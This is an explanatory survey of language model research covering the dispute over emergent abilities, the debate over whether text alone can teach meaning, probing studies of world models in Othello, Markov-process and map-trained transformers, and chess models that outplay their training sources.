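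These models' translations were therefore surprising partly because people didn't know what was in the corpus. The rest of the surprise is harder to explain this way, because a larger model could translate with far fewer demonstrations, perhaps by using similarities between languages.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, with one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, but a larger model, PaLM, beat chance.

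Many developers train all sizes of a model on the same amount of text. When only the largest can perform a new task from examples in the prompt, the text may have been sufficient to teach that ability, but the smaller models failed to learn it.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule can create the jump, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth improvement when they used measures such as cross-entropy.

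Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that cross-entropy was improving on six tasks where small models' accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought it was incomplete, because accuracy also jumps on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answers to get partly right. Multiple-choice scores can still hide progress. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong option stays at 0.4, the model's choice doesn't change.

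The dispute continued into 2025 and 2026. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a certain level. This threshold remains even with smoother measures of performance. They propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size, so that researchers could compare a small model trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly.

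Induction heads are a separate example of abrupt change. A bump appears in the training loss while they form. The loss registers partial improvement, so an all-or-nothing score cannot have created the bump. But this change happens within one model during training, so it does not show that abilities jump as models get larger.

Lu and colleagues, quoted in the same 2025 paper, argue instead that the supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, a large model's sudden success at an unfamiliar task may mean only that it has become good enough at using the examples in the prompt.

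## 2020 to 2026: the dispute over whether form can teach meaning

A model given "hot, cold" and "big, small" in its prompt can answer "tall" with "short". Specialists disagree about whether such a model knows what "tall" means. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

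Much of the dispute is a response to Bender and Koller (2020), who argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text can teach a model meaning. They say text contains only form, the observable marks of language such as ink, pixels or bytes.

### The octopus argument

The argument has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate with them.
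- A language model's training data contains only expressions.
- No learner can work out the relation from the expressions alone.

Bender and Koller conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents. One pair might join "Open the window!" to the wish for an open window. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent. They also recognize conventional meaning, which stays the same every time people use an expression, but they think this too needs a link to something outside language, such as a way to check whether a sentence is true.

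They support the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, and it handles small talk well. Later, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus may have noticed that "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar messages, but it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

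In a second thought experiment, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions. It then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. This doesn't require clever advice, but nothing in the model's training connected the word "dog" with any picture.

Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn "some reflection" of meaning from text, such as which words are similar. They also say a model might learn meaning if its training data contained more than form. Their argument therefore applies to base models and does not rule out a chatbot learning some meaning from human ratings.

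Bender and Koller were too pessimistic about what models could do. GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they thought such sums were beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 solved them that same year. However, *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, points out that the scenarios were meant as illustrations. Bender explained that the octopus story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and a correct sum does not show that anything was added to that input.

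### Sixteen positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the replies by their answers to four yes-or-no questions. Does a model have what he calls inferential semantics, a grasp of how expressions relate to one another? Do its words refer to things because of its internal structure? Do they refer to things because of outside causes, such as where its training text came from? Do outside causes make only chatbots' words refer to things, because people respond to what chatbots write?

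Four questions allow 16 combinations of answers, but Søgaard notes that the last two answers exclude each other, which leaves 12. He found defenders for only five and argues for a sixth. The table matches these six to the premises of the octopus argument.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Source of reference | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | none | none |
| Inference only | yes | none | meaning is a relation to something outside language |
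| Internal structure | yes | a match between the model's structure and the world's | no learner can work out the relation from expressions |
| History | yes | the past use of the words | the training data contains only expressions |
| Chatbots only | yes | human feedback | the same, but only for chatbots |
| Combination | yes | internal structure and history | the last two of the three |

Søgaard suspects that people who hold the syntax-only position really agree with the inference-only one. Both sides accept that models learn a great deal about how sentences are connected, and they may differ only over whether to call that knowledge "semantics".

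### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, conclude that meaning does not generally depend on a link to objects. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though they could not point to either. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" goes beyond the stamps anyone has seen. We would accept a stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, because we know that people pay for stamps and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes largely from such connections with other concepts.

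Text contains evidence of how concepts are connected because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to a result in physics, where researchers can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from repeated measurements of just one. The comparison makes it plausible that text reveals these connections, but it does not prove that a given model has learned them. Piantadosi and Hill say that this depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another, so knowing its architecture or training data is not enough to determine whether it has.

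Their examples are strongest against the idea that every meaningful word needs an object. Bender and Koller take a broader view, allowing communicative intents to be about abstract or imaginary things, including bank accounts. They could accept that "justice" has no physical referent and still say that a model never learns what people intend when they use the word.

Conceptual roles also leave some distinctions unsettled. The earlier travel notes would have been the same in a mirror-image country, so nothing in the role of "east" in those notes distinguishes it from "west". Piantadosi and Hill accept that roles learned from text are incomplete. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and agree that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

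### From structure to things

If the relations among a model's words resemble the relations among things, it may be possible to match the words to the things. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2017 study that aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them, without a list of which words had the same meaning. Søgaard adds that simple mappings can connect a language model's vectors to representations of images and to measurements of brain activity.

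The mathematician Max Newman raised a classic objection to such arguments in 1928. If we know only that some things are related in a certain structure, almost any collection with enough members fits that description, because we can always define relations that give it that structure. Søgaard replies that the distances between a model's vectors are fixed before anyone looks for a match, so finding one is not trivial.

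He claims only that a match gives words weak reference, meaning that it connects them to another representation of the world, such as a set of images, rather than to the world itself. If researchers supply some correct pairs to find the match, part of the connection comes from those pairs, much as the coordinates in the map experiments came from the probe's training examples. A match found without any pairs is better evidence that the structure was in the text.

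### Language as the sum of its texts

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) questions whether a model of language needs anything outside language. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything said and written. On this view, a model uses "justice" correctly if it has learned the word's connections to "law", "fairness", "crime" and thousands of other words. This resembles structuralism, which explains the elements of a language by their relations to one another. But Borchmann rejects the abstract "system of signs" in Ferdinand de Saussure's version.

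The definition makes it easy to say that language models model language. But A's question about her catapult also refers to coconuts, and redefining language does not show that the octopus could find a coconut.

Mańczak himself did not think that words could explain one another all the way down. Just as mathematicians prove most statements from others but have to start from axioms, he held that some words must be taken as self-evident. "Red" may be one of them. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports that the question of what "red" means always stumps his students, though those who can see colors know the answer from experience. Borchmann's position therefore depends on how many such words there are and how much else depends on them. (Later experiments test what models learn about color from text.)

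### Words with histories

Another reply accepts that reference matters but denies that a speaker has to learn it from experience. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Luke, who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The claim is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but it is still about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

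Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because a chain of use runs from Peano's own time to the sentence Luke read. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the pattern would refer to nobody because it would have no such chain behind it.

The words in a training corpus have histories too. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the premise that a model receives only form, and suggest that "Peano" in a model's output may refer to Peano for the same reason it does in Luke's message. This does not directly contradict Bender and Koller, who deny that a model can *learn* the relation between words and the world, because a model's words could have that relation even if the model had no way of knowing what they refer to. Gomes and Shyam make the related argument that people can build new knowledge on what others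 already know, without direct contact with the things it is about.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and perhaps on whether it can intend, in some minimal way, to use words as the community does. They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they warn against demanding more from models than from small children, who refer to things without being able to explain how.

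Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that the intention is essential. Saul Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, held that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag also argues that history alone cannot determine what a word refers to. He uses Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Even before anyone knew chemistry, "water" referred to different liquids on the two planets, apparently because each word had a different liquid in its history. But oxygen is also in the history of our word, since every sample of water contains it. History therefore explains why our word refers to water rather than the liquid on Twin Earth, but not why it refers to water rather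 than oxygen.

This is a good objection to relying on history alone, and it applies to people as much as to models. Something else has to narrow down what a word refers to. An intention might do so, but so might the inferences that speakers draw. People who expect to drink water and breathe oxygen are using the two words differently, and a model can learn such differences from text.

Søgaard reaches a similar view from another example, in which two models train on the same sentence, "Benny slams the door". One learns to expect "door" after "slams", and the other after "Benny". The word "door" has the same history in both models, yet the first seems to understand it better. He therefore combines history with internal structure, and suggests that history matters more for names and structure more for words such as color terms.

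### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which explains meaning by what happens in speakers' minds. They accept that causal histories may explain how an important but narrow class of words, such as names, refer. It is much less clear what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to, other than people's concepts. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when someone is speaking, and a language model has no obvious location.

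Baggio and Murphy hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same marks, and the difference is in what the reader thinks produced them. They also doubt that tokens can have a history of reference. For example, the program that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into the tokens "motion" and "lessness".

They conclude that neither language models nor their words refer, because models lack communicative intentions and the mental systems that give words their meaning. They agree with Bender and Koller about reference, but for a partly different reason, since in their view even an octopus that had visited the islands would need the right kind of mind for its words to refer.

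Baggio and Murphy see a practical difficulty with denying reference altogether. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano referred to nobody, we could hardly say the biography gets his life wrong. They suggest that the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, might count as members of our linguistic community. Readers could then treat "electron" in a model's summary as if it referred to electrons, and check the summary against physics.

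### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything if they were defined only by other symbols. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary without knowing any Chinese. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière raised the same question about neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They distinguished five things that people call grounding, including links to perception and to other words, and argued that the central problem is reference.

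Their answer draws on theories in which a state's content depends partly on its function. A smoke alarm's signal is about smoke because smoke triggers it and people chose the device for that purpose. Similarly, a model's internal state could be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training kept it for that reason.

Mollo and Millière argue that language models, chiefly those trained with human feedback, can refer to things without a body or a camera. If people reward correct answers, training favors internal states that track the facts. Bender and Koller could accept this much, because human ratings are more than form.

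Søgaard reads them as saying that only chatbots refer, and objects that this leads to absurd results. If a base model already performed so well that human feedback changed nothing, the resulting chatbot would have exactly the same parameters as the base model, yet on this view only the chatbot would refer to anything. If people then shared copies online, some of these identical copies would understand language and others would not.

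The objection is less damaging to someone who already thinks that history matters. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, and Luke's message differs from the ants' trail even if the marks are the same. But the objection does show that, on this theory, examining a model is not enough to tell whether its words refer.

### What assertions can reveal

Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on Java programs but never shown what they do when they run. They acknowledged that real code contains tests that state the expected result, such as an assertion that 2 + 3 equals 5, and that a suitable learner could use these tests as partial grounding.

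*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studied how far such assertions can help. The learner in the paper can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must give them the same representation if and only if they have the same value in every context, but it doesn't have to find out what the values are.

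This is possible if each expression has one value wherever it appears, and assertions reveal when two values are equal. The learner can list all expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression on the list that has the same value. If "5" is the first expression with its value, the learner represents "5", "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" all by "5". The learner has then grouped the expressions correctly by value without knowing anything about numbers outside the language.

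Expressions whose values change with context can defeat every such learner. For example, suppose a programming language has an expression "small", which is true when the current number is below a hidden limit, or always true if there is no limit. The learner has to decide whether "small" always has the same value as "true". It asks whether the two agree for each number up to a million, and the reply is always yes. If it answers that they are the same, it will be wrong about a language whose limit is a billion, and if it answers that they differ, it will be wrong about the language without a limit. Checking more numbers doesn't help, because a limit higher than all of them would produce the same replies.

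Gold's learners failed for a similar reason, and the theorem's conditions are as strict as his. The learner must be exactly right about every language in the family after finitely many questions. A learner that only had to be probably right could do better if it had some idea which limits were likely. The theorem therefore supports Bender and Koller's third premise for perfect recovery of meaning in some languages, but it does not show how much a model can learn from ordinary English.

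### Reading entailment from probabilities

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that a model's probabilities can reveal whether one sentence entails another, if the people who wrote its training text avoided saying things that added no information. For example, "The coach was an hour late" entails "The coach was late", but not the other way round.

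The test compares how often a second sentence y follows a first sentence x with how often the text ends after x. It then makes the same comparison for y following itself:

score(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / P(x, end)] − log₂ [P(y, y) / P(y, end)]

A repeated sentence tells the reader nothing new. If x entails y, then y tells the reader nothing new after x either, so writers should add y after x as rarely as they would repeat y. The two parts of the formula are then equal, and the score is zero. Using a repeated y as the comparison also cancels out the effect of y's length, because y takes the same effort to write in both cases.

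The table applies the test to invented figures.

| First sentence, then second | Second sentence per ending | Repetition of second sentence per ending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach was an hour late. The coach was late. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The coach was full. The coach was late. | 0.08 | 0.01 | 3 |
| The coach was late. The coach was an hour late. | 0.08 | 0.005 | 4 |

The first pair is the only one that scores zero and the only one in which the first sentence entails the second. Someone who knew no English could identify the entailment from the probabilities alone.

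The proof assumes that the model matches the distribution of its training text exactly. It also assumes that writers weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it, and so have a reason to leave out what the reader can already infer. A learner who doesn't know this about writers has no reason to trust the test, so extracting entailments from the text also requires an assumption about people.

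Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried a similar test on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). Across many models and datasets, the test identified entailment well above chance, though not perfectly. But the models gave entailed sentences relatively high probabilities, the opposite of the theory's prediction that these sentences would be especially unlikely.

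The researchers concluded that the original theory did not properly account for redundancy in human writing. People often repeat or spell out what follows from an earlier sentence, especially when they explain something. A writer might add "So the coach was late" to make the point of a story clear.

The experiment is evidence that next-token prediction teaches models something about entailment. It does not confirm the explanation in the 2022 proof, because the assumption about redundancy was wrong in a way that reversed the prediction. A better model of how people explain things might account for the result, but it would also need to predict new data.

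### What experiments can settle

Researchers can test which inferences a model draws and whether it draws them for the right reasons. Bender and Koller cited a 2019 study of BERT, a Google language model that had apparently learned to judge entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied heavily on word overlap between the two sentences and scored below chance on examples where the overlap was misleading. Søgaard now says language models judge entailment at least as well as humans. High scores still need the same kind of check, since a newer model may have found a less obvious shortcut.

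Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The claim is empirical but hard to refute, because they do not say which test, and a model that passes one could still fail another.

Skeptics can also change their minds about what a test measures. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes a 2015 discussion of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles meant to require common sense. Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose the challenge, said that if a statistical system passed, it was not the test they had thought it was. Systems later scored above 90%, and researchers found flaws that made the puzzles easier than intended. She was right in this case, but a skeptic who responded this way to every passed test could never learn anything from one.

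Other disagreements depend on how one defines "meaning". Bender and Koller said that if a system trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as one trained on translations, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Piantadosi and Hill could take the same result as evidence that the system had learned meanings, because they count the relations between concepts as part of meaning.

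According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick has proposed settling the question of grounding by studying models' internal representations. This could help decide whether a model has the conceptual roles that Piantadosi and Hill describe. It could not settle a dispute about a model's history, because Søgaard's identical base model and chatbot would give the same results in every such experiment.

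## 2022 to 2026: whether models reconstruct the process behind the text

Training a model on an artificial corpus, generated by a known program, lets researchers compare the model's internal representations with the process that produced the text. They can calculate the program's hidden state at every token and check that the text never mentions it. With ordinary English, nobody can fully describe the process that produced the text, and when a probe recovers a city's location from a model, the corpus may have stated that location.

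### A board that no text described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colors, which may have changed several times.

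The corpus contained 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3", with one token per square. The lists did not give the color of any disc or show that the squares form a grid.

In new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then removed every game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained another model on 20 million of the remaining games. This model's error rate was still 0.02% on games it could not have seen. Some of the boards may have been familiar, because different moves can lead to the same position, but the move sequences were new.

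The researchers next trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong, but about 26% on an untrained network.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the board from a model that had only stored the moves. Comparing against the untrained network partly controls for this, because its activity also preserves some information about the moves. But training might have made the stored moves easier for a probe to use without the model computing the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises this worry about the nonlinear probes.

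A simpler probe largely answers it. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for color reached only 75%. The color probes did worse because a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. If the model represents ownership, a probe for color has to reverse its reading every turn, which a weighted sum cannot do.

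Even 99% accuracy needs a baseline, because some of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probe with a board on which no disc ever changes color, and measures how much of the possible improvement the probe achieves:

share recovered = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the baseline were 80%, a probe with 90% accuracy would have closed only half the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The linear probe for ownership closed 92% of the gap from its own baseline, so the model's activity must contain information about the color changes.

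A model might still contain this information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the model's activity until the probe's reading of one disc's color changed. They then compared the model's next predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves it predicted and any legal moves it missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06, which memorized games cannot explain.

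Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector at each layer, which makes it unlikely that Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method produced the effect. The basic finding has also held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, learned similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found a linear representation even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

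### Many local rules

The original Othello model has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so the model can't work out the board by replaying the game move by move, as a person could. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that the model instead combines many rules about small parts of the board. For example, if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the model's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it.

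The model also seems to find legal moves by using local rules. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detect about 75% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corners are rarely playable early in the game.

The team's best guess was that the model has no single compact algorithm, though they could not rule one out. A commenter replied that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which might look like a mass of unrelated rules too if a computer ran them all at once. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. It does not change what the editing results show, which is that the model uses a representation of the board, however it computes that representation.

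The model does not always need the whole board, though. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it apparently uses both the board and simpler rules.

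### What an ideal predictor has to track

The moves in an Othello game determine the board, but most text leaves its causes uncertain, so the best a predictor can do is track the probabilities of the possible causes.

Suppose the weather on a road is either stormy or fair, and stays the same from one day to the next 90% of the time. Each day a traveler writes one word, either "late" or "prompt". The word is "late" 75% of the time on stormy days and 25% of the time on fair days. This is a hidden Markov process, a Markov chain whose states the reader cannot see.

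Before the first note, the probability of a storm is 0.5. If the note reads "late", the probability that the day was stormy rises to 0.75. The weather has a 0.9 chance of staying the same overnight, so the probability of a storm on the second day is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A second "late" raises that probability to (0.7 × 0.75) / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.875. The probability of a storm on the third day is then 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8.

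| Words so far | Probability that the next day is stormy | Probability that the next word is "late" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| late | 0.70 | 0.600 |
| late, late | 0.80 | 0.650 |
| late, prompt | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| prompt, late | 0.55 | 0.525 |

The last two rows contain the same words in a different order, so counting words is not enough. But someone who has the right probability of a storm can forget the words, because they add nothing further about the future. Researchers call the list of probabilities over hidden states a belief state. The general rule for updating it is

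b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

where b is the current list and x is the word that has just appeared. T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i produces x and that state j comes next.

Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For example, a text might endlessly repeat 0, 1 and the result of a coin toss (recorded as 0 or 1), and a reader might start at a random point. Whether the first two digits the reader sees are "10" or "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But "01" only occurs just before a coin toss, so the digit after next is certain to be 0. After "10", it is 1 with a probability of 75%. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit equally well but could do worse on the one after.

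A network that carries forward only a summary of the text has to preserve such distinctions. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so what it must represent at each point is less clear in theory.

### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on hidden Markov processes. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear probe found the same fractal in the transformer's activity. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text, the probe's output collapsed to the center of the triangle, which showed that the probe could not create the fractal from unrelated activity.

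Another process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). So the model represented distinctions that did not affect the next token. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

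These processes had three to five hidden states and used two or three different tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test how the transformers updated their belief states.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters produced by hidden Markov processes. The researchers had designed 30 of the 40 processes, so the models are unlikely to have trained on those. Linear probes recovered the belief states with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the belief state in the models' activity with an unrelated one made their predictions much worse. Other edits to the same part of the activity had little effect on the predictions.

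On this evidence, a large model can find the structure of an unfamiliar process from a prompt and track its hidden state. But Balcells and colleagues had chosen processes that the models predicted well. Even on these, Qwen3.5-9B, the model they examined most closely, typically predicted only about as accurately as a predictor that used the last three to five letters. The model's internal activity usually contained more useful information than its predictions reflected.

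### Legal turns on an impossible map

Predicting legal moves can be easy without any knowledge of the board. For example, in a game with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, players might be allowed to drop a disc into any column that still has room. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for tests that look further ahead. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "East". They trained some models on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with the street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

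If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. The table shows how often the models met this condition, and how often they still produced a valid route when the researchers replaced 10% of their turns with other legal ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location recovered by a probe | Same continuations from the same place | Valid routes with detours |
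|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The continuation test is strict, since allowing even one direction after only one of the two routes counts as a failure. The detour test is more practical. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time, but it could rarely recover when sent another way.

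Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

A probe can recover the current location from a model that lacks a consistent map, because a map also has to specify which places connect, and the probe does not test that.

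### Orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a model should learn this easily if it had already learned Newton's mechanics. For each of five sets of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The five formulas were all different and nonsensical, and three did not involve distance. By contrast, a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities learned the correct law.

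That comparison is not entirely fair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which can hardly be inferred from its positions because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier sun. This could explain some of the errors, but not the missing distances, which a model can calculate from the positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the earlier study turned positions into tokens. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, with a vector that started out random, so the model had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. The model learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate.

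When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, the result depended on how many earlier positions the model could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The simulations were simpler than in the earlier study, and the probes do not prove that the models used these quantities. Still, the model with the longer context predicted positions better, so good predictions did not require Newton's law. An ellipse also describes the source, but it doesn't give the force.

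### As far as the training text tests it

A perfect predictor has to track everything in the source that affects what comes next. A very good but imperfect model can miss distinctions that barely affect its training loss. If ignoring a distinction raises the loss by 3 bits, but only at one token in a million, learning it would lower the average loss by just 0.000003 bits per token, so training does little to favor a model that learns it.

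The Othello models show a similar pattern. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained models further to output the whole board. The models' boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. The models had recovered enough of the board for the task they were originally trained on.

In the 2024 study, the Othello model trained on random games passed the consistency tests and coped with unexpected moves, while the one trained on championship games did neither. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games rarely show what happens after a bad one, just as shortest routes rarely show the way back from a wrong turn.

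The training sets of random games and random walks were also much larger, which could explain part of their advantage. But the model trained on routes with altered street lengths handled detours no better than the one trained on ordinary shortest routes, even though it had more than ten times as many routes to learn from, so variety seems to have mattered more than the number of routes.

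## 2023 to 2026: combining what many authors wrote

### Mistakes that cancel out

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on thousands of players' chess games, mistakes included, from the free site Lichess. They found that some of the models played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. The researchers made three training sets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models received the moves and results as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

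Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three levels. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not do better than the players it learned from.

The two successful models played this well only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting in the program that picks a move from the model's probabilities. Such a program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the program almost always choose the most likely move.

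Suppose the right move has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong moves have 0.2 each. Sampling from these probabilities picks the right move 40% of the time, while choosing the most likely move picks it every time. This works because the players who erred made different mistakes. If half of all the players had made the same mistake, choosing the most likely move would always repeat it. The table shows how often the program picks the right move in each case.

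| Temperature | Scattered mistakes (right move 0.4, wrong moves 0.2 each) | Shared mistake (right move 0.3, popular mistake 0.5, two others 0.1 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best source at a temperature of 1, if every source is equally likely to have produced the answer to any given question. Sampling from such a model is like picking a player at random for each move, so its average score is the average of the players' scores. A low temperature makes the choice a majority vote instead. This explains much of how an imitator can beat its sources. Training still only teaches the model to match them, and the improvement comes afterwards from how the program uses the model's probabilities. Even a single source would be enough, if that player knows the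 right moves but sometimes plays at random.

The benefit of lowering the temperature was concentrated in a few positions. By Stockfish's estimates, the lower temperature raised the 1000-capped model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

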